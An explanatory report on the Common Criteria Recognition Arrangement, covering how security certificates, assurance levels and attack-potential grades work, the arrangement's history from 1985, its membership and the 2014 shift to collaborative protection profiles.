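# The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement and how far states accept each other's security certifications

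## What a security certificate says and what it means to recognise one

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is an agreement between governments to accept one another's certificates for the security of IT products. Once a laboratory in one member country has examined a product, its maker can sell it to a government in another member country without paying for a second examination. The certificates are based on a single international standard, the Common Criteria, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC publish as ISO/IEC 15408. Government agencies from twelve countries, listed in Part 5 of the Common Criteria (2022), hold the copyright jointly with ISO and IEC. Several are intelligence or defence bodies, including the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate and Sweden's Defence Materiel Administration. The standard is still being revised, and a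 fifth edition of its first part, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), came out in May 2026.

A state that accepts a foreign certificate relies on work it did not see, done by people it does not employ. States have differed considerably over how far they will do this. Governments would face the same choice if they began to certify how well AI developers guard their models and had to decide how far to rely on certificates from abroad.

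### From the maker to the buyer

In a hypothetical case, a Swedish company makes a firewall, a device that filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet. A Japanese ministry wants to buy it, and its purchasing officers ask for a Common Criteria certificate. Both countries belong to the CCRA.

The company starts by writing a security target, which names the product, the threats it should withstand, the environment it will work in, the security functions it offers and the depth of examination the company wants. The Common Criteria Project, the group of governments that developed the standard, described the security target in a brochure of about 1998 as the basis for an agreement between developers, evaluators and consumers on what security the product offers and on the scope of the evaluation. The company therefore largely decides what the laboratory will examine.

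The vendor also decides how much of the firewall the evaluators examine. The standard calls the part under examination the target of evaluation, which the brochure defines as "that part of the product or system which is subject to evaluation". It need not be the whole product. The Swedish company might include the packet filter, the administrator's login and the event log. It might exclude the module for encrypted remote connections and the web page for managing the firewall remotely, and tell administrators in the manual to keep both switched off. The customer still receives the excluded parts, in the same case and under the same product name. If the ministry switches remote management on, it is running a configuration that nobody evaluated.

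Assumptions narrow the claim further. The company may state that the firewall is in a locked room and that its administrators are competent and honest, and the evaluators will then assume both are true. Such assumptions may not match ordinary use. For example, Microsoft obtained certificates for Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 against a set of requirements that assumed every other system on the network was under the same management and security policy. Very few computers with an internet connection meet that condition.

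Buyers can limit this freedom by requiring products to meet a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls. Unlike a security target, it isn't specific to one company's product, and either a community of users or a developer may write it. If the Japanese ministry insists on a particular firewall profile, the Swedish company has to cover everything in it, and the ministry can compare the result with a rival product that met the same profile. The 2022 edition of the standard also allows "exact conformance", a strict form under which the evaluation may not go beyond the scope of the profile. A collaborative protection profile, or cPP, is one that an international group has written and the CCRA has endorsed, with agreed test activities.

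Once the security target is drafted, the company hires an evaluation laboratory, usually a commercial firm accredited for this work. The evaluators first check the security target itself, because muddled claims would make the rest of the evaluation pointless, and then examine the firewall against it. They take one class of evidence at a time: design documents, user guidance, the way the company develops and delivers the product, tests, and vulnerabilities. The evaluators raise a problem, the developer answers it or changes something, and the evaluators look again, a process that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, likens to ping-pong. By November 2017, ENISA counted 1,864 certificates from European laboratories on the Common Criteria's public portal, at a rate of around 150 a year.

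The laboratory sends its findings to a national certification body, which oversees the laboratories, checks their reports and decides whether the work supports the claim. In Sweden this body is part of the Defence Materiel Administration (FMV). Oversight matters because the vendor pays the laboratory and wants its product to pass. When the certification body is satisfied, it issues the certificate and publishes a report on what the evaluators examined.

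All members share the same criteria, but national institutions apply them. Part 1 of the Common Criteria (2022) leaves the legal and administrative framework for evaluation outside the standard, so two countries can apply the same text with different supervision, staff and strictness. A foreign buyer has to worry about those differences, and they are why states need a recognition agreement as well as a shared standard.

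The ministry in Japan now has a certificate, a report and a security target, and it ought to read the security target. The introduction to Part 1 warns that an evaluation "has meaning only in the context of the security properties that were evaluated" and of the methods the evaluators used. Purchasers should check whether that context fits their own needs. The ministry must also decide for itself whether to put the firewall into service on its network, and the evaluation is only one input to that decision. The standard has no criteria for the mathematical strength of encryption algorithms, or for administrative measures, such as staff vetting, that have no direct link to the product's technical security functions. The standard acknowledges that such administrative measures can add a great deal of security.

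The certificate also covers only the version of the firewall that the evaluators examined. If somebody finds a flaw a year later and the company changes the software to fix it, the ministry has to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. According to the 1998 brochure, changes after a product enters service may call for a new evaluation.

### How deep the examination went

In the Common Criteria, an evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a grade from 1 to 7 for how deeply the evaluators examined a product. Each level is a package of requirements on the developer and the laboratory, and includes at least the requirements of the level below it. The table follows ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2024), a draft revision of Part 5. Its last column gives the vulnerability analysis level (AVA_VAN), which has a separate scale from 1 to 5.

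| Level and official name | Evidence required | Depth of testing | AVA_VAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | A short security target, a description of functions and interfaces, user guidance | Laboratory tests the product against its description and searches public sources for known weaknesses | 1 |
| EAL2, structurally tested | A full security target, a basic design, the developer's own test results, secure delivery procedures | Laboratory runs its own tests, confirms a selection of the developer's results and analyses vulnerabilities | 2 |
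| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller architectural design, controls on the development environment | More complete coverage of the security functions, with tests against the design as well | 2 |
| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A modular design, the implementation itself (for software, the source code) | As EAL3, with a vulnerability analysis that draws on part of the implementation | 3 |
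| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | Design descriptions in a semi-formal notation, a well-structured internal design | Tests down to the level of modules | 4 |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal (mathematical) model of the security functions, a layered and simple design | Rigorous analysis of test coverage | 5 |
| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A formal presentation of the high-level design as well | Tests down to the implementation; laboratory confirms all of the developer's results | 5 |

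The developer's cooperation becomes much more important at higher levels. A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help and at very little cost. EAL2 requires design information and test results, but no more effort than good commercial practice already involves. From EAL3, the evaluators also examine the place where the developer works, because someone who can tamper with a product during development does not need to attack it afterwards. At EAL4, the developer has to give the evaluators access to the implementation. ISO/IEC describe this as the highest level likely to make economic sense for an existing product line. Above EAL4, a company has to design the product with the evaluation in mind. EAL7 is currently practical only for products with a narrow security function that suits extensive formal analysis. Makers of data diodes, which let data through in only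 one direction, have claimed it.

Vendors can also add to a level. A company may take EAL4 and replace its vulnerability analysis with a stricter one, or add a requirement that no level contains, such as a procedure for repairing flaws. The standard calls this augmentation, and sales brochures mark it with a plus sign, as in "EAL4+". The plus sign doesn't show which requirement the vendor added, and additions can differ greatly in how demanding they are. A vendor may not claim EAL4 if any of the level's requirements is missing.

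A higher level means that the product was examined more deeply, not that it is safer. The standard defines assurance as grounds for confidence that the product meets its stated security requirements, and the vendor, or whoever wrote the protection profile, chose those requirements. Suppose that a competitor offers the Japanese ministry a firewall with an EAL4 certificate that covers only packet filtering, while the Swedish firewall has an EAL2 certificate that covers packet filtering and remote management. If the ministry intends to manage its firewalls remotely, it learns more from the Swedish firewall's certificate, because the competitor's does not cover remote management, the function most exposed to attack. If two products are certified against the same claims for the same operating environment, the higher level does give better reason to believe those claims. It is still not proof,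 and laboratories have passed products in which researchers later found serious flaws. In Recital 7 of the Cybersecurity Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, EU legislators ask that information for the public stress that even a high level of certification cannot guarantee complete security.

Certificates for individual products also don't cover how those products work together. If the ministry runs certified software on a certified operating system, it has findings about each product but no formal assurance about how they interact. A separate set of packages exists for evaluating such combinations, but they cover only attackers up to the second-lowest grade, because the evaluators usually have less design information about the parts than they would get from evaluating each one separately.

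### The attacker whom the evaluators assume

The AVA_VAN scale answers a question that matters more to many buyers than the EAL: how capable an attacker did the evaluators have in mind? Their unit is attack potential, a measure of the effort it takes to exploit a weakness. ENISA lists the factors in its guidance on rating attacks:

- the time the attack takes
- the attacker's expertise
- the attacker's knowledge of the product
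- access to the product
- equipment

Evaluators rate an attack on each factor and combine the ratings to place the attack in a category. From lowest to highest, the categories are Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and Beyond High.

Suppose the firewall has two weaknesses. Anybody with a laptop and a script from the internet could use the first to get past the login in an hour. Exploiting the second would take months of a specialist's time, confidential design documents and expensive laboratory equipment. At AVA_VAN.2, which belongs to EAL2 and EAL3, the evaluators have to show that the product resists attackers with Basic potential, so the first weakness would make the firewall fail the evaluation but the second would not. AVA_VAN.3 raises the attacker to Enhanced-Basic, AVA_VAN.4 to Moderate and AVA_VAN.5 to High. At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluators survey publicly known weaknesses and try them,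 without the fuller analysis that starts at AVA_VAN.2.

The grades also affect which weaknesses a buyer learns about. A product can pass with known weaknesses that only a stronger attacker could use, called residual vulnerabilities. In a note for Swedish evaluators, FMV asks them to report only those in the category just above the one they tested, which is Enhanced-Basic for an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation. This is because an evaluator looking for simple attacks will seldom notice the possibility of a very hard one, so a list of hard ones would be haphazard. The Japanese ministry therefore cannot assume that no such weakness exists just because the Swedish report lists none. If the ministry mainly fears a foreign intelligence service, which has ample time, specialists and equipment, an EAL2 certificate is little evidence that the product would resist it.

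A higher EAL does not always mean that the evaluation assumed a stronger attacker. EAL2 and EAL3 assume the same attacker, as do EAL6 and EAL7. A vendor can also augment an EAL, for example by combining the design evidence of EAL4 with the stronger attacker assumed at AVA_VAN.5. When governments argue about which certificates to accept from each other, both the EAL and the AVA_VAN level matter, because the EAL alone can mislead.

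### What a state accepts when it recognises a certificate

FMV certified the Swedish firewall, and the ministry that wants to buy it is in Japan, so the CCRA applies. Its 2014 text defines recognition as acknowledging that certification bodies and laboratories in another member country appear to have done their work "in a duly professional manner" and in line with the arrangement's conditions. The recognising state then gives the resulting certificate the same weight as its own.

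Recognising a certificate is a judgement about the process that produced it. When the Japanese certification body recognises a Swedish certificate for a firewall, it relies on the Swedes having used the same criteria and methodology, and on peer assessment, in which experts from other members examine a national certification body at work. It does not inspect the firewall, repeat the tests or read the source code, because the arrangement exists to avoid repeating evaluations. A state can be right to recognise a certificate even if the product has a vulnerability, because competent evaluators can miss things. If a careless laboratory passes a product that happens to be sound, recognising the certificate is still a mistake, even though no customer is harmed.

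The word "appear" means that the recognising state judges the foreign work by what it can see from outside, which is much less than the foreign certification body could see. The recognising state therefore does not vouch that the work was good.

Equal weight means only that the Japanese authorities treat the Swedish certificate as they would treat a Japanese one for the same evaluation. The Swedish certificate therefore satisfies any purchasing rule that a Japanese one would, but it does not help the Swedish company with any part of the Japanese government that gives no weight to certificates. Recognition does not oblige the ministry to buy the firewall, or to agree that the security target covers what the ministry needs.

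Under Article 18 of the 2014 text, the arrangement also creates no legal obligation, so if Japan declined to honour the certificate, neither Sweden nor the company could enforce recognition in court. Members presumably comply out of self-interest, since a government that turned away other members' certificates could expect the same treatment for its own vendors. A certificate carries no warranty either. If an intruder gets through the firewall, the certificate gives the ministry no claim against the Swedish body that issued it or the Japanese body that recognised it.

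Recognition applies only within a stated scope, which BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA* sets out for German vendors. Since September 2014, the arrangement has covered evaluations against a collaborative protection profile and other evaluations up to EAL2, with or without flaw repair. The Swedish company's EAL2 certificate falls within that scope. If the company had paid for an EAL5 evaluation, Japan would not have had to recognise the extra depth of evaluation beyond EAL2.

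States have treated foreign certificates in four ways. CCRA members recognise each other's certificates up to a common minimum, and each decides for itself whether to recognise anything above it. A smaller European group, under the agreement of SOG-IS (2010), recognises far more demanding evaluations in a few technical domains, such as smart cards. The European Union has based its own certification scheme, the EUCC, on that agreement. The United States and Canada jointly run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program for cryptographic modules, so neither has to recognise a certificate from the other. China and Russia certify products themselves and do not accept foreign certificates in place of their own.

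## How states came to accept each other's evaluations, 1985 to 2012

The first widely used criteria for judging the security of computer systems were the American Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC), better known as the Orange Book. The National Security Agency (NSA) developed them in the early 1980s, and the Defense Department made them a standard in 1985. Evaluators placed each system in a class, from D at the bottom through the C and B classes to A1. Each class specified both the security features a system had to have and how closely evaluators had to examine it, so no class suited a buyer who wanted a few simple features examined very closely.

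France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom built on the Orange Book and agreed on a more flexible set of criteria, the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). The European Commission announced ITSEC in September 1990, according to ECMA's *Secure Information Processing versus the Concept of Product Evaluation* (1993), a report by an association of computer makers. Under ITSEC, the vendor described the product's security features, and the evaluators separately graded their confidence in them on a scale from E1 to E6. In early 1993 Canada published a third set, the CTCPEC, which combined the American and European approaches. By then US officials had also drafted new criteria that borrowed from Europe.

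The three sets overlapped, but passing one did not automatically mean passing another. A company that wanted to sell the same operating system to the American, Canadian and German governments could face three sets of requirements and three rounds of documents and tests. Cisco, the network equipment maker, later argued in *CC Embrace Reform Extend* that a patchwork of national certification rules would add substantial cost and uncertainty to product development. Cisco had an obvious interest in saying so, but governments also stood to lose, because a vendor put off by the expense might not submit its product, leaving officials with fewer evaluated products to choose from.

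In April 1996 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in cooperation with the NSA, recommended the Orange Book's class C2 as an acceptable minimum for general use where the threat was low. It advised that products evaluated at a similar level under the Canadian or European criteria would also be acceptable. NIST conceded that full equivalence between the three sets of criteria was hard to establish, as it later recounted in *Common Criteria: Launching the International Standard* (1998). It was willing to overlook the differences for low-assurance products, where a mistake would presumably do the least harm.

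### Europe agrees first

The four ITSEC governments had shared criteria from 1990, yet the first European agreement to recognise certificates took effect only in 1998. The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 7 April 1995* (95/144/EC) advised member states to use ITSEC in their national schemes. This was for an initial two years, to meet immediate needs in the trade and use of IT, according to *Council recommendation on common information technology security evaluation criteria*, a summary from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The EEA Joint Committee (1996) decided to add the recommendation to the agreement that extends much of the EU's single market to Norway and other neighbours.

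One point of the recommendation led to a recognition agreement. The Senior Officials Group for Information Systems Security (SOG-IS), a committee attached to the European Commission, approved it on 26 November 1997. The agreement came into force in March 1998, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. The eleven signatory states, including Norway and Switzerland from outside the EU, agreed to recognise ITSEC certificates in general.

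The second version of the agreement followed in April 1999 and added certificates based on the new Common Criteria. Its ten signatories agreed to recognise certificates up to EAL7, the highest level, but only from the certification bodies of France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The Dutch body was added in January 2009. In 2010 the European governments rewrote the agreement and limited recognition above EAL4 to certain kinds of product.

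The members also gave themselves some means of enforcement. Under SOG-IS's *Mutual Recognition Agreement of Information Technology Security Evaluation Certificates* (1999), a member could complain that another country's certification body had stopped following the rules. If a majority of the management committee found the complaint substantiated, experts from other members would examine the body. If the body failed the examination and had no prospect of recovering within a reasonable time, two thirds of the committee could strip it of the right to issue recognised certificates. The members could also expel a state that flagrantly ignored its obligations. However, the agreement, like the later CCRA, was not legally binding.

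### Merging the criteria

Meanwhile, in June 1993, seven organisations from Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States began to merge their competing criteria into one set, which became the Common Criteria. They finished a first version in January 1996, tried it out on several evaluations, invited public comment and then revised it extensively. The second version was ready in spring 1998, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it as a standard the following year.

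To keep older evaluations useful, the drafters designed the evaluation assurance levels so that EAL2 to EAL7 roughly matched the Orange Book's classes C2 to A1, although NIST warned that no exact conversion existed. This presumably made the change easier for governments and vendors that had already paid for evaluations. Like ITSEC, the new standard let a buyer or vendor choose security features and depth of examination separately.

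On 5 October 1998 senior officials from Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States signed an arrangement to recognise each other's Common Criteria certificates. The Netherlands had helped to write the standard but did not sign because its evaluation programme was not yet in place, Gene Troy of NIST explained in *Common Criteria News*. The US deputy commerce secretary, Robert Mallett, promised vendors that they would no longer have to get a system evaluated "in one country after another", GCN (1998) reported. British officials already had an example in Oracle7, a database that a laboratory in the United Kingdom had evaluated and the US Air Force's Air Mobility Command was using. They described it as the first commercial product certified under the Common Criteria.

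In 1998, Michael Jacobs of the NSA expected FIPS 140, the North American standard for cryptographic modules, to merge into the Common Criteria, but it did not, and the United States and Canada still run a separate programme for it.

Australia and New Zealand joined in October 1999, after the existing members assessed their joint evaluation programme and approved them unanimously, according to NSA's *Australia and New Zealand Join International Computer Security Product Arrangement* (1999). Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain signed on 23 May 2000. NSA's *Membership in International Computer Security Arrangement Increases to Thirteen Nations* (2000) reported the new total of thirteen members.

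### The terms of May 2000

The thirteen states signed a new text, the CCRA's *Arrangement on the Recognition of Common Criteria Certificates* (2000), which covered certificates from EAL1 to EAL4. The signatories did not explain this limit, but EAL4 is usually the highest level that makes economic sense for an existing product line, so this range probably included most commercial products. They expected separate agreements between fewer states to cover some sensitive government systems, and left members free to make such agreements. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were already doing this, recognising certificates up to EAL7 among themselves and up to EAL4 with everyone else.

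Only government organisations or agencies could take part. Finland was represented by its finance ministry, Norway by its defence command and Canada by its signals intelligence agency. The founders distinguished members that issue certificates through a national certification body ("certificate authorising" participants) from those that only use certificates issued elsewhere ("certificate consuming" participants). They reasoned that a non-governmental body might be able to certify products, but only a government could commit to recognising foreign certificates.

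The arrangement began with seven issuing states and six certification bodies, because Australia and New Zealand shared one. The six states that joined in May 2000 were all consuming members. A consuming member needed no evaluation capability, only an interest in using certified products. It committed to accepting certificates from abroad but issued none of its own. Its vendors could still have products evaluated at a laboratory in an issuing country, and its ministries gained a longer list of evaluated products.

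Consumers also had power over who else could join. Every country had one vote on the management committee, and all existing members had to consent before a new country could join or a new certification body could be accepted. Greece, which had no scheme of its own, could therefore in principle have blocked a new issuer. Before being accepted, a certification body also had to let experts from another member watch it certify a product at EAL3 or EAL4.

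Once a certification body was admitted, CCRA members had less control over it than European members had over theirs. Assessments were due at least every five years but were voluntary, and the government behind the body could withdraw its consent even after one had begun. The text had no procedure for expelling anyone. If talks failed, a dissatisfied member could stop recognising the disputed certificates and notify the committee. The wording was also softer, since CCRA members only "plan to" recognise certificates, while European members "commit themselves" to doing so. Perhaps governments could accept looser controls because less was at stake at EAL4 than at EAL7.

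All the members also had to agree to any change to the text. The management committee agreed on a new direction in Paris in September 2012, but the lower ceiling took effect only two years later, after every member had signed.

### One governmental certification body per country

The CCRA accepts only one certification body from each country and refuses purely commercial ones, but its founders did not write these restrictions. In the preamble of 2000, they accepted that non-governmental bodies could do trustworthy work and said the arrangement should provide for them. They also defined an issuing member as one that represents "one or more" certification bodies. The European text of 1999 also allowed for several bodies in one country.

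The rule against commercial certification bodies, and against having more than one body per country, dates from 18 September 2006. Two consuming members that wanted to start issuing certificates had asked whether either was allowed. In the CCRA's *Multiple CBs within one country / Commercial CBs* (2006), the management committee admitted that some clauses would permit both, but decided that neither fitted the arrangement's intent. In its view, recognition depended on mutual trust between governments as well as on compliance with standards. Officials develop that trust by meeting, debating interpretations and observing each other's work, and only government bodies could be members.

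The committee also questioned whether commercial bodies would be competent to license and supervise laboratories, and whether they could afford as much oversight as a government body. It was concerned about impartiality too. The vendor already pays the laboratory, and if the certification body also depended on vendors for its income, both would have a commercial reason to let the product pass.

The 2000 text also normally required members to share one another's confidential material only with their own staff and with government officials who needed it. A private certifier would not fit easily into that system, particularly if peer assessment required its employees to inspect a competitor's work abroad.

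These arguments are much stronger against commercial bodies than against several public ones. The committee gave no separate reasons against having several public bodies, but some are easy to think of. Foreign experts would have to assess each additional body, and if two bodies in one country competed for applicants, vendors could choose the more lenient one, even if both belonged to the state.

A government body also has interests of its own. It may want domestic companies to export more, and in several countries it belongs to an intelligence service. The founders partly anticipated the first problem by requiring a new certification body to declare that no law or official order gave it, or the products it certified, an unfair advantage, but this was only the applicant's own statement.

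The rule still applies to applicants, and the CCRA's *About The Common Criteria* directs them to the 2006 decision. In practice, members interpret "governmental" broadly. The bodies on the current list include a national research institute in Poland, a standards institution in Turkey, Spain's intelligence service and India's electronics ministry.

### Who has joined and who has stopped issuing

Membership doubled between 2000 and 2014 and has kept growing since. Most of the later figures below come from the CCRA's *News and Events* (2025).

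| Date | Members | Change |
|---|---|---|
| October 1998 | 5 | Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States sign |
| October 1999 | 7 | Australia and New Zealand join |
| May 2000 | 13 | Finland, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain join |
| September 2014 | 26 | Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, India, Israel, Japan, Malaysia, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden and Turkey have joined since 2000 |
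| June 2015 | 25 | Singapore leaves |
| June 2016 | 27 | Singapore returns, Qatar joins |
| September 2019 | 31 | Ethiopia, Poland, Indonesia and Slovakia have joined since 2017 |
| December 2024 | 33 | Belgium and Jordan join |
| August 2025 | 36 | Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus have joined since June |

The US Defense Department Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2025) gives 35 members as of July 2025. Cyprus accounts for the difference. Its Digital Security Authority dates the country's entry to July, but the CCRA announced it on 5 August.

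As of September 2026, the CCRA still has 36 members, which do not include China or Russia. Half of the members issue certificates: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Malaysia, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Turkey and the United States. The other 18 are consumers, which only use them. Every state that has joined for the first time since 2014 joined as a consumer, and only Poland and Qatar have since begun issuing certificates, both since early 2023. The growth in membership therefore mostly shows that more governments are willing to accept foreign certificates, and is much weaker evidence of how many can evaluate products themselves.

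Some states have withdrawn or reduced their role. Singapore left in 2015 because it could not staff and fund its CCRA work at a level it considered satisfactory. It returned a year later as a consumer and became an issuer in January 2019. New Zealand gave up its issuing status effective October 2021. The announcement said the change better reflected New Zealand's "level of effort", which implied that Australia had been doing most of the work in their joint programme.

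The British departure was more significant because the United Kingdom had helped write both ITSEC and the Common Criteria. In October 2019 its National Cyber Security Centre announced that it had stopped issuing certificates, partly because weak demand from British buyers and developers made a national scheme a poor use of the centre's resources. The centre also argued that security depends on how companies develop products, how organisations design their systems and how quickly they respond to threats, and that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant.

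None of the three governments complained about other members' certificates, though they would be unlikely to do so in an official notice. The United Kingdom still recognises those certificates and said it would keep helping to write the requirements for products it cares about.

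## Recognising only what every member can reproduce

The United States lost confidence in its own product evaluations about ten years before the United Kingdom stopped issuing certificates. It kept its NSA-run scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), but in 2009 began to move from assurance levels to protection profiles. The CCRA's management committee took a similar approach in 2012, and in 2014 the members cut back what they recognise. Supporters of the change argued that states should recognise only results that laboratories in other member countries could reproduce.

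### Why the United States gave up assurance levels

Before the change, in the 2008 and 2009 fiscal years, NIAP accepted products into the American scheme if they followed a US government protection profile or aimed for EAL4. A vendor that chose EAL4 paid for a fairly deep evaluation but could write its own security target.

Many in the industry thought poorly of the results. Wesley Higaki, who directed product certification at the security company Symantec, admitted in Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) that "we're just going through the motions". Vendors complained about cost and delay, and security specialists thought the evaluators were checking paperwork rather than the product.

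By June 2009, NIAP was planning to drop its profiles for "medium robustness", the middle of three grades of protection, according to Carothers (2009) in *New NIAP Strategy on the Horizon*. *EAL Certification is Dead*, by the software vendor Forum Systems, dates the move away from assurance levels to October of that year. In about 2014, NIAP's director, Janine Pedersen, said that the scheme had stopped issuing EAL certifications almost two years earlier.

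One reason was that vendors decided what the laboratory examined. According to Forum Systems, they typically submitted only a small part of a product to speed up the evaluation, then advertised the high assurance level without mentioning how little it covered. Forum Systems sells security products, so it might have wanted to make rivals' certificates look bad. But Cisco, which had many certificates of its own, conceded in 2011 that vendors had used security targets to draw "very specific boundaries" around the evaluation. It thought this had confused customers and weakened recognition between countries.

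NIAP also objected to using one scale for every kind of product. Pedersen said in Federal News Network's *NSA revamps processes to more quickly approve commercial technology* that the levels "were trying to be a generic one-size-fits-all for any technology". An EAL requires the same types of evidence for an encrypted drive as for a firewall. It doesn't require the laboratory to check whether the drive's encryption key survives in memory after someone cuts the power, a check that matters a great deal for a drive but hardly at all for a firewall. Pedersen called the result "much more of a paperwork exercise than actually testing the product".

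Finally, US officials had found that two laboratories could evaluate the same product and reach vastly different results, depending on what each decided to measure. Cisco also listed inconsistent results among the frequent criticisms of the Common Criteria. Neither gave figures, so the evidence is insiders' testimony. If they are right, this is a serious problem for a recognition agreement, because a buyer in Japan would need to know which Swedish laboratory had done the work before deciding how far to trust the certificate.

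The NSA had doubts about very deep evaluation as well. It withdrew a high-robustness profile for separation kernels, small pieces of software that keep programs on one computer strictly apart. It said that supporting these evaluations had run into problems with cost, complexity, scale and keeping the assurance up to date once the kernel ran on complex commodity platforms. The profile already had fixed requirements, so the difficulty came from the depth of the work rather than from vendors choosing what to have evaluated.

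The new policy had modest early results. Two Samsung phones, the Galaxy S4 and S5, completed evaluation before they went on sale, which Federal News Network called the programme's only major success since the change. Pedersen still saw tenders from US agencies that demanded an EAL. She warned the agencies that they would get either no valid offers or an old product.

### The vision statement of September 2012

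The CCRA's management committee met in Paris on 17 September 2012 and agreed on a new direction. The committee's chair announced the decision at that year's Common Criteria conference, according to Global Security Mag's *ICCC 2012*.

In its *Vision Statement*, the CCRA Management Committee wanted to raise the general security level of ordinary commercial products without severely affecting their price or availability. It proposed that groups of governments, vendors and laboratories write shared profiles (cPPs) and supporting documents, so that evaluations would give "reasonable, comparable, reproducible and cost-effective" results. It then said that recognition "should be based on the achievable common level of the cPPs".

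The committee presumably reasoned that recognising less could raise security, since a few deeply evaluated products do little for the average buyer, especially if each vendor has chosen its own claims. If every firewall has to provide the same functions and pass the same tests, weaker products have to improve and buyers can compare all of them. The committee also hoped that several countries would adopt each cPP in their purchasing, which would bring in more products, increase competition and reduce prices.

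The more detailed rules follow from the aim of reproducible results. The CCRA Management Committee limited the assurance requirements in a cPP to EAL2, or up to EAL4 if the cPP's writers could show that different national schemes would be able to repeat the more demanding work. A cPP could not depend on arrangements peculiar to one country's scheme. It could name encryption standards but was also supposed to leave room for algorithms that individual governments had approved.

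Vendors also lost some freedom, because a certificate that claimed conformance to a cPP could not include extra security functions or a higher level of assurance. If a vendor wanted an additional function examined, the committee strongly recommended a separate security target and evaluation, which other members would recognise up to EAL2. The same limit applied to ordinary protection profiles, including those that one government had written for its own purchasing, which did not count as cPPs however good they were.

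The committee expected products that met a cPP to be good enough for most situations, and it allowed governments to ask for more where they had national requirements, such as national security. Countries could also agree on deeper evaluations with each other, as the SOG-IS members already did.

All the members accepted the idea of cPPs, but two objected to limiting everything else to EAL2. The CCRA Management Committee, which did not name them, planned further workshops to persuade them. Since the new text needed every member's signature, both must eventually have accepted the limit. The new arrangement took effect on 8 September 2014. During the talks, the evaluation company atsec had guessed that it would arrive between the beginning of 2016 and the middle of 2018.

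### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 of the 2014 text sets out which certificates the members plan to recognise. A product certificate qualifies if it claims compliance with one of the following:

- a cPP that an endorsed international group has developed and maintains under the arrangement's rules, with assurance activities selected from the levels up to and including EAL4, and flaw remediation
- EAL1 or EAL2, and flaw remediation

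Flaw remediation (ALC_FLR) is an optional family of requirements for how a developer receives reports of security flaws, fixes the flaws and gets the fixes to users.

The activities in a cPP are "selected from" those up to EAL4, so a cPP does not have to contain the whole of EAL4 or of any other level. Its writers choose activities that suit the type of product, with EAL4 as the upper limit. If a cPP requires less than EAL4, a vendor cannot get EAL4 recognised by paying the laboratory to do the rest. BSI, the German certification body, notes that the vendor must use the cPP strictly as its writers intended. The arrangement also covers certificates for protection profiles themselves, where a laboratory has checked that the profile is sound.

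Products without a cPP lost the most. Suppose the Swedish firewall company also makes a server operating system, for which no cPP exists, and has it evaluated at EAL4. The Japanese ministry then considers buying it. Apart from the national security exceptions, what Japan should recognise depends on the date.

| Swedish evaluation | What Japan should recognise | What the ministry may rely on |
|---|---|---|
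| Certificate issued in 2013 | The whole of EAL4 | Examination of the modular design and source code, and a search for weaknesses open to Enhanced-Basic attackers |
| Under way on 8 September 2014, certificate issued in 2016 | The whole of EAL4, under the transition rules | The same |
| Begun in 2017 after the transition, certificate issued in 2018 | The parts of the evaluation up to EAL2 | Examination of a basic design, tests of the product, and a search for weaknesses open to Basic attackers |

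The transition lasted 36 months, until 8 September 2017. During that time, members applied the old limit to evaluations already under way and to updates of older certificates. Certificates issued before 8 September 2014 stayed recognised under the old rules.

The Swedish laboratory did the same work in all three cases, and the certificate still has EAL4 printed on it. The ministry can read the Swedish report and draw its own conclusions from the deeper analysis. But if a Japanese purchasing rule requires EAL4, the arrangement no longer gives the company grounds to expect that its 2018 certificate will be accepted. Japan could ask the company to have the additional work redone.

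The EAL2 option also doesn't resolve NIAP's complaint about narrow boundaries. A vendor can still write its own security target, leave out the awkward parts of the product and obtain a certificate that 35 other governments plan to recognise. The lower limit only gives buyers abroad less reason to mistake the certificate for proof of a thorough examination.

### How a group writes a cPP

An international technical community writes and maintains each cPP. Under the vision statement, the CCRA's development board, which handles the arrangement's technical side, asks the management committee to approve each area of technology. The technical community then adopts rules on membership and voting and publishes its drafts. The board votes on whether to accept the finished profile, and it may consider only profiles that meet the common rules and have enough people to maintain them.

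Common Criteria's *International Technical Communities and Collaborative Protection Profiles* says each group should include at least developers, government experts and evaluators. It says vendors should send engineers, because marketing staff and certification specialists may be useful at the first meeting but cannot do the technical work. Government experts know the threats and how officials will use the products. Evaluators can point out when a proposed test would cost more than it is worth.

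Vendors therefore help write the requirements their own products must meet. Pedersen described early notice of future requirements as a benefit to companies that take part. Vendor involvement could lead to lenient requirements, but leaving vendors out had also caused problems. Cisco complained that governments had often written profiles largely by themselves, which slowed the work and produced requirements that did not fit real products.

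The supporting document should make the results reproducible. It lists the activities the evaluator must carry out for each requirement. If a profile requires a network device to record failed logins, for example, the evaluator may have to enter a wrong password and look for the entry in the log. A laboratory in Norway and another in India should then get the same result. The ND iTC, the group responsible for network devices, also expects the activities to help developers prepare and to show buyers what the laboratory tested and how deeply.

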